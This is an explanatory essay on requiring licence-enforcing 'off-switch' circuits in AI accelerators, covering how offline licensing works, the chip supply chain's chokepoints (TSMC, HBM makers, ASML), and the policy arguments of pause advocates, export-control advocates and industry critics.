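# Requiring Operating Licences in AI Chips Through Foundries, Toolmakers and Export Law

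## What a licence-enforcing chip is and how AI chips are made

In his January 2025 essay *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a way to pause AI development through the chips it runs on. He considered what regulation he would support if the risk from AI were high and superintelligent systems might be only five years away. He would start with legal liability for the people who use, deploy or build AI systems. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90–99% for one to two years at a critical period, to give humanity more time to prepare.

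Buterin's scheme would put a small trusted chip inside industrial-scale AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received all three required signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation. Buterin excluded consumer devices, and he set the target below 100% partly so that nobody would have to put kill switches in laptops. The same signatures would work for every device, so the signatories could not authorise one company's machines without authorising everyone's. He called the scheme a stopgap, reasoning that a computation that needs a supercomputer today will probably fit on a laptop in five years.

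An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known examples. An operating licence is a time-limited, cryptographically signed message that a chip must hold to keep computing, like the permission that Buterin's hardware would need every week. A licence-enforcing chip is an accelerator that stops or slows down when its operating licence lapses. Governments could impose a mandate, a legal requirement that companies build all advanced accelerators this way. A mandate would have to bind particular companies, so how the chips are made matters as much as the cryptography.

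### How an operating licence works

Researchers usually call the technique offline licensing because the chip needs no permanent internet connection. Its owner can fetch a licence and pass it to the chip by any route, including a hand-carried storage device. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a deliberately minimal design that relies on firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts.

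The regulator signs each licence with a secret private key. The chip holds a mathematically linked public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one, so an owner who reads it out of the chip still cannot forge a licence. Each licence is a small file containing the identity number of one chip, a serial number for the licence, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week.

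The chip then goes through the following steps:

1. When it starts up, or when its allowance runs out, it searches its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks the licence. The identity number must match its own, the serial number must be higher than that of any licence it has already used, the allowance must be a sensible figure, and the signature must match the regulator's public key.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and does no computing until its owner supplies a valid one.
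4. If a licence passes, the chip stores the serial number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

A licence of this kind expires through use, so a chip in constant service uses it up in days, while a chip in a warehouse can keep it indefinitely. Petrie chose clock cycles because they track running time closely and every accelerator can count them. Other proposals measure the work a chip does. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives each chip a budget of floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that make up AI training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests counting either operations or memory transfers.

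Designs also differ in what happens when the allowance runs out. Petrie's chip stops altogether, while O'Gara and colleagues allow for either a shutdown or reduced capacity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms, describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND that cuts a GPU to 1% of its computing performance.

A later design moves the check from firmware into the chip's circuits. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block generates a random number, which the owner forwards to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence valid only for that number, and the block checks the signature before adding to its allowance of operations. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls with each operation the block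 permits. While the allowance is zero, the block withholds a small but essential function, such as addition or data routing, so the whole computation goes wrong. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary logic around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs roughly 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 accelerator.

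Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, meaning that the chip is off by default and stays on only while it keeps receiving licences. An authority cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown building, but it can always begin a pause by not signing any more licences. Each chip would then run until its remaining allowance was gone, so the length of a licence determines how quickly a pause takes effect. Petrie's 2025 design allows for licences that last some days, so that a broken network connection does not shut down a legitimate data centre.

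Owners could delay a pause by saving up unused licences. Petrie's 2024 paper proposes that regulators require each chip to show that it has used its earlier licences before it receives more. The chip would do this with an attestation, a signed statement about its own identity, software or state. The paper also suggests that each licence might need signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds, so that stealing one private key would not be enough to forge a licence.

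A politically important difference between Petrie's licences and Buterin's signatures is that each licence is valid for a single chip or a single block, so an authority can cut off a stolen shipment, or a whole country, while leaving everyone else's chips running. Buterin deliberately ruled this out because he thought a pause that officials could apply selectively would lead to exemptions for militaries.

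### Operating licences and export licences

Export control is a government's power to stop sellers from shipping sensitive goods abroad without permission. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Ansari explains that the rules use performance thresholds to define which chips they cover, and that they also apply to chipmaking equipment. An export licence is BIS's permission for a shipment to a particular buyer or country.

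An export licence governs the movement of a chip, and nothing in the chip records it. Once an ordinary accelerator has been delivered, it works for anyone who has it, even if it is later smuggled to a forbidden country. An operating licence governs the use of the chip for computing, and the owner has to keep renewing it for as long as the chip is in use. A company in Texas buying accelerators for a data centre in Texas needs no US export licence, but under a mandate it would need operating licences like every other owner.

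The two can work together. Petrie wrote his 2024 design to support the October 2022 controls. If inspectors visited a data centre and found chips missing, the regulator could refuse further operating licences for those chips, wherever they had gone. Location verification is a more modest aid to export control. It provides evidence, from signals or inspections, that a chip is in the country where it is supposed to be, but does not by itself stop the chip from running. Buterin mentioned it and a hardware registry among the simpler proposals for a pause that others had already explored.

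### From design to data centre

Making an accelerator starts with design, usually by a company that owns no factory. The company's engineers turn a description of the circuits into a layout of tens of billions of transistors. They would add any licensing circuits at this stage. Designers routinely buy ready-made blocks from other firms and place them in their own layouts, and Petrie's 2025 paper proposes adding security blocks in the same way.

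Nvidia is the leading designer, and the only one O'Gara and colleagues name at this stage. Its position looks less secure than when they wrote, because cloud companies now design accelerators for their own use, known as custom ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), such as Google's TPU. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits* quotes an estimate by Kim Dong-won, head of research at KB Securities, that Nvidia will account for 38% of world demand for high-bandwidth memory in 2027, Google for 37% and AMD for 13%. These are forecasts of memory purchases, not shares of chip sales, but they suggest that by 2027 a rule aimed only at Nvidia would miss more than half of the field.

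The finished layout goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The foundry builds up the circuits on discs of silicon, called wafers, by lithography. A machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, chemical treatment transfers the pattern to the material underneath, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the most advanced DUV tools, so it can draw finer lines in a single exposure. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. In DUV it competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan.

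The patterns come from a set of masks, which work somewhat like photographic negatives. Every chip that the foundry prints from the same masks carries the same circuits. Petrie's 2025 design makes the authority's public key part of the pattern, so that nobody can misconfigure or swap it after manufacture.

Foundries group their manufacturing methods into generations called process nodes, with names such as 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm. The names no longer correspond to the size of any particular part of a transistor, but a smaller number still means denser and more efficient chips. In the second quarter of 2026, AI server processors kept the Taiwanese foundry TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines running at full capacity, and its 2 nm node brought in revenue for the first time, as 聯合新聞網's *研調：台積電第2季晶圓代工市占72.5%創新高穩居龍頭 擴大和三星差距* (2026) reported.

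TSMC dominates this stage, with a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea came second with 5.9% and SMIC of China third with 5.4%, according to the same data in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). China's three largest foundries together had about 8.5%, down from a peak of about 9.7% in 2022, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026).

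These figures cover contract chips of every kind, from phone processors to power-management parts. TSMC's share of AI accelerators is almost certainly higher, since so few companies can run the manufacturing processes that accelerators use. Describing 2023, Ansari lists TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the dominant manufacturers of advanced logic chips and counts fewer than two dozen plants worldwide for chips below 14 nm.

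A processor that does trillions of operations a second needs data delivered quickly, so accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. A "base die" at the bottom of each stack connects the memory layers to the processor. Three companies supply almost all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron of the United States 18%, according to Counterpoint Research data reported in 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding).

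The ranking of HBM suppliers changes more than the list of suppliers does. SK hynix had held 64% a year earlier, but by October the investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken it, with third-quarter HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Bernstein based its estimate on Korean export statistics, not the companies' accounts, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) of China is a fourth sizeable supplier in the wider market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, from which HBM is built. It took 9% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

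Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks into one unit. Conventional packaging puts a finished chip in a protective case with electrical contacts. An accelerator needs thousands of very fine connections between its parts, so the packager mounts the processor and memory stacks side by side on a shared base that carries the wiring. TSMC leads in advanced packaging too, with a process called CoWoS. Some of the work goes to outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package chips for others. 三立新聞網's *台積電Q3營收再創佳績 CoWoS再找「這家」當幫手！* (October 2026) reported that TSMC was bringing in another outside company to help with CoWoS.

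The packaged accelerators then go to contract server manufacturers, such as Taiwan's Foxconn and Quanta, which mount several on a board with ordinary processors and networking equipment and fit the boards into racks. More firms compete at this stage than at any earlier one, and the work needs much less specialised machinery than chipmaking. The racks go to data centres, mostly those of large cloud and AI companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. A Samsung executive quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily estimates that smaller "neocloud" companies, which rent out computing power for AI, make up about 8% of the market. Under a licensing system, the data centre operator's software would routinely collect requests from the chips, send them to the authority and load the licences that came back.

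### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage of production with so few suppliers that controlling them controls the product. EUV lithography is the clearest case in this chain because it has a single supplier. Advanced manufacturing has one dominant foundry and HBM has three producers, while server assembly and data centres involve many more companies and countries.

Because the supply chain is this narrow, a rule on a few producers could reach every later chip. Suppose a government barred foundries from printing any accelerator above a certain total processing performance, the measure of computing power in US export rules, unless its layout included licensing circuits. Nvidia, Google and a start-up with its first design would all face the same condition, and their customers would find only licence-enforcing chips on sale, without any inspector having to visit them. A rule on memory or packaging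 would deny a necessary part to accelerators that lacked the circuits. ASML sells machines to foundries but does not print their chips, so a rule on ASML would have to set conditions for the foundries that buy from it.

Such a rule could leave nearly all chip production unaffected. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. The rule would apply only to new chips. AI chips already in use were made without licensing circuits, although Petrie argues in a 2024 paper that a firmware update could give some of them a weaker form of the same mechanism.

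The reasoning holds only while buyers have no alternative suppliers and some government can impose rules on the existing ones. TSMC is Taiwanese, SK hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and ASML is Dutch. The United States has direct authority over Nvidia and Micron. It regulates foreign producers mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which extends its export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

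## The case for imposing operating licences where chips are made

Two groups want chips like these. Advocates of a pause want governments to be able to slow or stop AI development if it becomes too dangerous. Advocates of export control want to keep advanced chips out of China and other restricted countries. Few people in either group have proposed exactly the mandate described above, and some ask only for chips whose location can be verified. But both groups' proposals would apply to the same few producers, and some researchers work on both problems. Petrie and Onni Aarne, for example, have each written about licences for export enforcement and similar devices for arms control.

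### Keeping a pause possible

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In this paper he argues only that governments should keep the option of restraining AI development, because they may otherwise lose it for good.

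Barnett notes that training one of the most capable models may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. He therefore argues that governments have to act before training, which needs a large, visible cluster. His plan would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather large clusters into monitored data centres, and track every new accelerator until it reached one of them.

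The plan fails if too many chips are in unknown places. Smuggled chips leave few records for investigators to follow. Ordinary sales to many small buyers also spread the hardware, and a government that expects a ban might stockpile chips in advance. Barnett worries about the absolute number of untracked chips. Although most of the world's AI computing power sits in a few large data centres, enough hidden chips for one big training run could undermine the plan.

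Better algorithms make each hidden chip more dangerous. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, a hidden stock of chips could do three years from now what would take 27 times as many chips today.

Barnett says that neither he nor anyone else knows how many untracked chips would be too many. He takes this as a reason to act early, since governments might notice the limit only after passing it. This argument for caution will persuade only readers who think a pause might one day be worth having. They would not have to accept much, since Barnett expects his measures to cost little today and none of them stops anyone from developing AI.

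He finds new chips much easier to track than those already sold, because few factories make them. He calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" and wants to preserve it with export controls on chipmaking equipment. He also suggests that governments require the next generation of accelerators to carry a tamper-resistant location mechanism that owners cannot switch off. A chip that failed to prove its location would stop working. This comes close to an operating licence, although no authority would decide each week whether the chip could run.

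Barnett's plan builds on a draft treaty from the same institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. A group that stayed just under that limit would have to train continuously for about two years to reach the banned amount.

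The treaty would use the chokepoints directly. Monitoring would begin at fabrication and cover processors, high-bandwidth memory, testing, packaging and assembly. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Even sales of chipmaking equipment between members would need approval from both the United States and China.

None of this depends on operating licences. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors, because they expect on-chip controls that can withstand a capable state to take another two to five years, and in November 2025 they knew of no significant progress towards them. They still want the coalition to develop such controls, which would let owners use more of their chips for harmless work with fewer inspections. The delay is a reason to start early, since a government that waited for a crisis before ordering the controls would not have them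 in time.

### A treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He would begin with the United States and its allies. The agreement is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states that have not met international safeguards. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of the newest AI chips to states without adequate safeguards on AI. A new international agency would help set the safeguards and check compliance.

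The agreement would grow in four phases. Members would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies. Second, they would hold each owner responsible for missing chips and audit a random sample. Third, they would require security features on the chips. Finally, they would withhold chips from countries that stayed outside the system.

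For the third phase, Belfield argues for acting at the point of manufacture. Members make all the latest chips on their own territory, so they could demand these features on every one. One feature on his list, "remote enforcement", is an operating licence under another name. Another would let a large training run begin only after several parties had signed, giving each a veto, much as Buterin's scheme does.

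Belfield finds the chip trade easier to control than the nuclear trade. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so hoarding them would not protect a country for long. He expects self-interest to keep members in the agreement, since a state that regulates its AI companies will not want to supply a "compute haven" that undercuts them.

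Belfield concedes that the agreement would give outsiders more reason to smuggle chips, build their own supply chains and find algorithms that need less computing power. He also accepts that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the conditions, and that China could see the agreement as another hostile act. But he points out that it would offer China a way to regain access to chips that current controls deny it.

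### Arms control between rivals

A pause that included China would need a device that neither side suspected of serving the other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a device for this purpose, called a flexHEG, which places a second processor beside the accelerator inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The second processor can certify what the accelerator has done, or block work that breaks an agreed rule.

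A device that only verifies a chip's past work relies on the threat of punishment. A state could move some chips to a secret site, report them lost and refuse further checks. If the device enforces the rules itself, it still blocks forbidden work on the missing chips. Aarne and Petrie distinguish fixed rules, which bind every owner equally, from the power to restrict particular machines at will. Operating licences can give their issuer that power, which is useful against smugglers but alarming to a rival whose data centres depend on the licences.

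Under one proposal, two blocs that distrust each other could each supply a processor for the same device, which would lock unless the two outputs matched. Inspectors from both sides would watch the factories, and an international body would examine about one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices through production, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. That is too low to rely on alone, so the proposal adds independent testing and random allocation of devices to customers.

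Aarne and Petrie also point out that a country able to make its own advanced chips could start leaving the device out, and nothing in the existing devices would prevent it. The requirement therefore binds such a country only while it consents, but a country that has to buy its chips must take what the producers sell.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that if a government can show that licences bind its own companies, foreign governments have more reason to accept limits on theirs.

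### Making export controls work

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that export controls concentrate computing power in fewer countries, so a treaty would need the cooperation of fewer governments. This gives researchers who want a pause their own reason to support the controls. Most supporters have the more immediate aim of stopping restricted buyers from getting the chips.

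The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an early and detailed case for using operating licences in export control. Its report *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argued that export controls worked poorly by themselves. They had to be broad to be effective, but broad controls would cost American companies sales, push foreign customers towards suppliers outside the United States and annoy friendly governments. They were also hard to enforce, and smugglers were already moving AI chips.

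CNAS proposed putting part of the enforcement inside the chip. A security module would stop the chip from working unless it had approved, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required it, a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator could refuse to renew the licence if the owner had obtained the chip in breach of an export agreement. As a first step, companies could use firmware to add an early version to accelerators bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling, and tie the operating licence to the terms of the export licence.

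Many of the components for operating licences already existed. Apple used similar mechanisms to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and Google used them to check that nobody had compromised the chips in its data centres. But companies had not designed these products to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. CNAS estimated that leading firms could close this gap in 18 months to four years. It also observed that the whole supply chain for the most advanced AI chips was in a few allied countries, so only those countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanisms in every such chip.

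The reward for chip companies would be access to markets. The Commerce Department would promise in advance to treat chips with specified security features more leniently, perhaps allowing sales to lower-risk customers in China. RAND researchers explored a similar bargain in 2024, looking for technical features that might justify exempting accelerators from the controls. In December, CNAS (2024) repeated that well-designed mechanisms could make export restrictions more "surgical", but warned that the same category of technology included undesirable designs.

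*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a later policy proposal, reverses the incentive. It would keep existing restrictions and apply new ones only to less secure chips. A chip could earn certification through mechanisms such as location verification and offline licensing, which a company would add to avoid losing a market it already had.

Current campaigners ask for less than operating licences. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues for a bill that would require location verification. It cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips, worth $5–7 billion, into China in 2024. In September of that year, Belfield had judged chip diversion relatively small. If the later estimate is roughly right, it would be much harder for his registry and audits to work, and chips that stop working after a theft become more attractive.

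The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also claims that verification would allow more exports. It argues that BIS must now either restrict sales broadly, which drives customers towards Chinese alternatives, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. If officials could verify that chips had stayed with the approved buyer, they could approve sales they would otherwise refuse and concentrate their investigators on suspicious cases.

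The logic is sound, but BIS would still have to choose to approve the sales. CNAS's advance commitments would settle that point, because the government would state its conditions for approval before companies did the engineering. More export approvals would not necessarily mean more chips sold, because TSMC's most advanced AI lines are full. Wider exports would at first mostly change which customers received the chips.

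Barnett would also object to more exports, because he counts legitimate sales abroad as a form of proliferation. He would rather have small buyers rent computing power from a few large data centres than own accelerators. Requiring chips to prove their location might reconcile the two groups, but only if the proof were hard to fake and someone had the power to act on it.

### The argument they share

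The proposals differ in purpose and in how much control they seek, but the case for acting on producers rests on four premises.

1. *A few firms in a few countries make nearly all advanced accelerators and their essential parts.* This is the best supported of the four, on the evidence of the foundry, memory and lithography markets.
2. *The concentration will last long enough.* Belfield notes that the supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build. Barnett adds that new manufacturing processes have historically needed decades to mature. These are inferences from history, and they say more about newcomers starting from nothing than about a state that already has foundries. Timing matters too. On CNAS's estimate, work that began in January 2027 would produce a secure design between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, and licence-enforcing chips would need longer still to replace the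 older ones.
3. *Governments can bind the producers by law.* CNAS and Belfield take encouragement from the fact that the producing countries are American allies, several of which already cooperate on export controls. A requirement to change the design of every accelerator would ask more of them than a refusal to sell to China.
4. *Engineers can build the device.* It must stop an unlicensed chip, resist an owner who wants to disable it, and cost little enough for honest customers to accept. Commercial security features show that the basic functions work. Nobody has yet shown that they would survive a determined state.

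If all four hold, a rule on a handful of companies would put the device into almost every new advanced accelerator in the world.

Export control can manage with weaker versions. It needs the United States to be able to regulate the companies that make the chips restricted buyers want, and it gains something from every year that remains true. It does not need licences on chips that stay in America. The device can also be imperfect. CNAS thought that a chip that revealed tampering without preventing it might be enough where inspectors could visit occasionally. Smuggling becomes a much worse business if thousands of chips have to be broken into one at a time as well as shipped.

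A pause would require stronger versions of these premises. The law would have to cover domestic sales as well as exports, and Google's custom chips as well as Nvidia's. The industry would have to stay concentrated until licence-enforcing chips had become common, and then throughout the pause. The device would have to withstand governments that believed their security depended on defeating it. Scher and colleagues rely less on the fourth premise by using inspectors, but their approach is far more intrusive.

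For a pause to work, governments would also have to find or outlast the accelerators made before the mandate, and dangerous AI would have to keep needing many advanced chips. Export control largely does not depend on either condition. Barnett accepts that control through hardware would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Export control could still give advocates of a pause much of the hardware they want. CNAS noted that governments would not have to use the required features immediately once the most powerful chips had them. A designer might put licensing circuits into both domestic and exported chips to avoid making two versions. The circuits in American data centres could then remain unused until a law required operating licences in the United States.

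## The case against, and the questions that divide the two sides

Opponents object to circuits of this kind even if no government ever uses them. The best-known statement of their view is Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in August 2025. Most of the other published objections concern the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would make companies verify the location of export-controlled AI chips. Operating licences would go much further than the Act, so some of these objections are stronger against licences, while a few hardly apply.

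### A new point of failure

Nvidia argues that good security comes in layers, so that no single flaw can bring down a system, and that an off switch built into every chip would give attackers one target that controls everything. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in ordinary computer processors, governments and companies worked together to remove them. Nvidia sees a mandatory switch as a flaw that the law would forbid companies to remove. It also objects to any control that the owner cannot refuse. It accepts the "find my phone" feature, which users can turn off, but compares a hardware switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

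The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which has long opposed government backdoors in encryption, names RAND's and CNAS's proposals for operating licences among the mechanisms it fears. It notes that American companies, hospitals and armed forces buy the same chips as foreign customers, so an attacker who learned to trigger the chips' shutdown could use it against the country that had required it. People could die if a medical or safety system had no backup. Older chips would also keep their flaws after designers had found a better design.

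Parts of this case do not apply to operating licences. Nvidia mostly objects to secret backdoors, whereas an operating licence would be public and owners would load it themselves. Its list of products at risk includes game consoles and casino machines, which the proposals for a pause would not cover. Offline licensing also reveals less than critics of location tracking assume, because the chip does not need to contact a server and the licence gives nobody access to the owner's data.

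The serious danger is that the signing key could be stolen or lost. A thief who copied it could issue licences to anyone, and the mandate would stop working. Petrie's 2025 design fixes the public key in the chip's circuits, so the authority could not change that key after a theft. If the authority lost the signing key, honest owners' chips would stop as their allowances ran out.

A central service can also fail without any attack. In November 2026 a Microsoft outage disrupted Outlook and Teams around the world and forced traders to go back to using the phone and fax, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Longer licences would give an authority more time to recover from such a failure, but a pause would take longer to take effect.

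The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes a disaster in which American chips everywhere stop working. This is a particular difficulty for advocates of a pause, because they want governments to be able to do something close to this on purpose. They would have to show that nobody else could shut down the chips and that essential services would survive a shutdown. Buterin's rule that the signatories must authorise every device or none makes it harder to protect essential services, because the signatories could not keep a hospital's machines running while stopping an AI company's.

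Critics often cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It protected phone calls and other messages but gave the government a way to read them. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy mistakenly describes this major flaw as a way in for unauthorised people. It also says that only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The closer lesson for operating licences is that owners may find a way round a control they do not want.

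The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, answers Nvidia largely by agreeing with it. The paper also opposes kill switches and stresses that nobody may read the bill as requiring one. It says location software would run separately from the chip's main work and could not stop it. It contrasts the location checks with the Clipper chip, a classified project that exposed people's messages, because companies would run the checks themselves and report only credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This is a good defence of location checks, but supporters of operating licences cannot use it because it depends on the promise that the chip will keep running.

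### Untested technology

The industry also doubts that the technology is ready. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026), Semiconductor Industry Association president John Neuffer refused to support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He warned that unproven features would be costly and damage trust in American chips.

Nvidia belongs to the association, but its engineers may be more confident. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Act, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the measures. Newsroom America relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, points to public evidence as well, noting that developers have demonstrated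 location checks on Nvidia H100s using signal delays.

Trade associations want proof that such checks work at global scale before Congress requires them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can prove that the checks work at that scale without deploying them. Both sides have commercial interests. Chip companies earn money on a chip wherever it ends up, and the six companies that wrote in support of the Act specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology, as Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* reports.

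Cost is a weak objection to location checks. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a sceptical analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of servers. By comparison, Nvidia took $2.4 billion from sales of its less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

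The association's word "untested" is a fairer description of operating licences than of location checks, because nobody has tested the licensing device against a determined state. Operating licences would also require new circuits. CSIS says that major changes to a chip usually take two to three years, and that designing a leading accelerator at the 5 nm node costs more than $500 million. Companies could avoid much of that expense if a mandate gave them time to add the circuits to designs they were already planning.

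Nvidia has meanwhile taken two steps towards its critics, though neither amounts to accepting a switch in the hardware. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company now plans to require some overseas AI cloud companies to use its own tracking software. Huang, its chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that the government sets policy and Nvidia's duty is to "comply fully", according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026).

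### Paying rivals to build around the chokepoints

A chokepoint gives a government power only while other countries would rather buy the product than make it. Every use of that power gives those countries a reason to make the product themselves and sends customers to the firms that try.

CSIS applies this argument to the Chip Security Act. Beijing has already used earlier US controls to justify large investments in Biren and Moore Threads, two Chinese designers of AI chips. CSIS expects Beijing to present even limited tracking as American overreach. Buyers in Asia, the Middle East and Europe could also turn to French, German, Dutch or Israeli suppliers, even if their chips were no better, because those chips would come without American enforcement. CSIS notes that European and Asian firms marketed alternatives to the Clipper chip on grounds of privacy and sovereignty.

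Toolmakers face the same problem. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, Eastland reports. The Match Act, another bill that congressional leaders have agreed to put in the annual defence package, would force US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). ASML would lose money it could spend on research, and Chinese toolmakers would gain customers that have no other supplier.

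Defenders of controls can answer that China wants to be self-sufficient whatever Washington does. It created a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made domestic chips a goal of its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year, long before the October 2022 rules. This is strong evidence of Beijing's intentions, but weaker evidence that it would have moved as fast without the controls. A Chinese AI company that can buy a good Nvidia chip has little reason to put up with a worse domestic one, and chipmakers improve partly by serving demanding customers. CSIS does not settle the matter either, because a government may cite US controls to justify money it would have spent anyway.

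Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that verification would allow more exports. Its main sponsors, Cotton and Huizenga, conceded in March 2026 that no tool is foolproof but predicted that better safeguards would open new markets. Some buyers would probably accept a traceable chip if the alternative was no chip, but it is less clear how many would choose one that a foreign authority could shut off.

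The erosion argument changes when the requirement falls on producers. An Israeli or French designer offering chips free of American controls would, for now, still need an advanced foundry and high-bandwidth memory. If the mandate bound TSMC and the three memory makers, the designer's chips would also need licensing circuits. To avoid the requirement, a country would have to build its own factories, and perhaps the tools inside them. That would take far longer than designing a chip, but if the country succeeded, the chokepoint would be gone for good. Erosion therefore matters less to someone who wants a pause within a few years than to someone who wants controls that last for decades.

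### Running on another country's permission

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Chinese officials cited claims, which CSIS says came from US experts, that the chips could track users' locations or could be disabled remotely. The Trump administration had reversed a restriction on H20 sales to China only weeks earlier.

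Nvidia denied the accusation, and Reber repeated the denial in his August statement, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported. In the same statement, he assured Beijing that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches and urged Washington not to require any.

Under a US mandate for operating licences, Nvidia could explain who held the keys and how the licences worked, but it could not truthfully deny Beijing's accusation that an outside authority can stop its chips. The H20 dispute shows how quickly suspicion of a switch can become a diplomatic problem. But the dispute also suited a government that wants its companies to buy Chinese hardware, so it is poor evidence of what China would accept in a treaty that gave it a share of the control.

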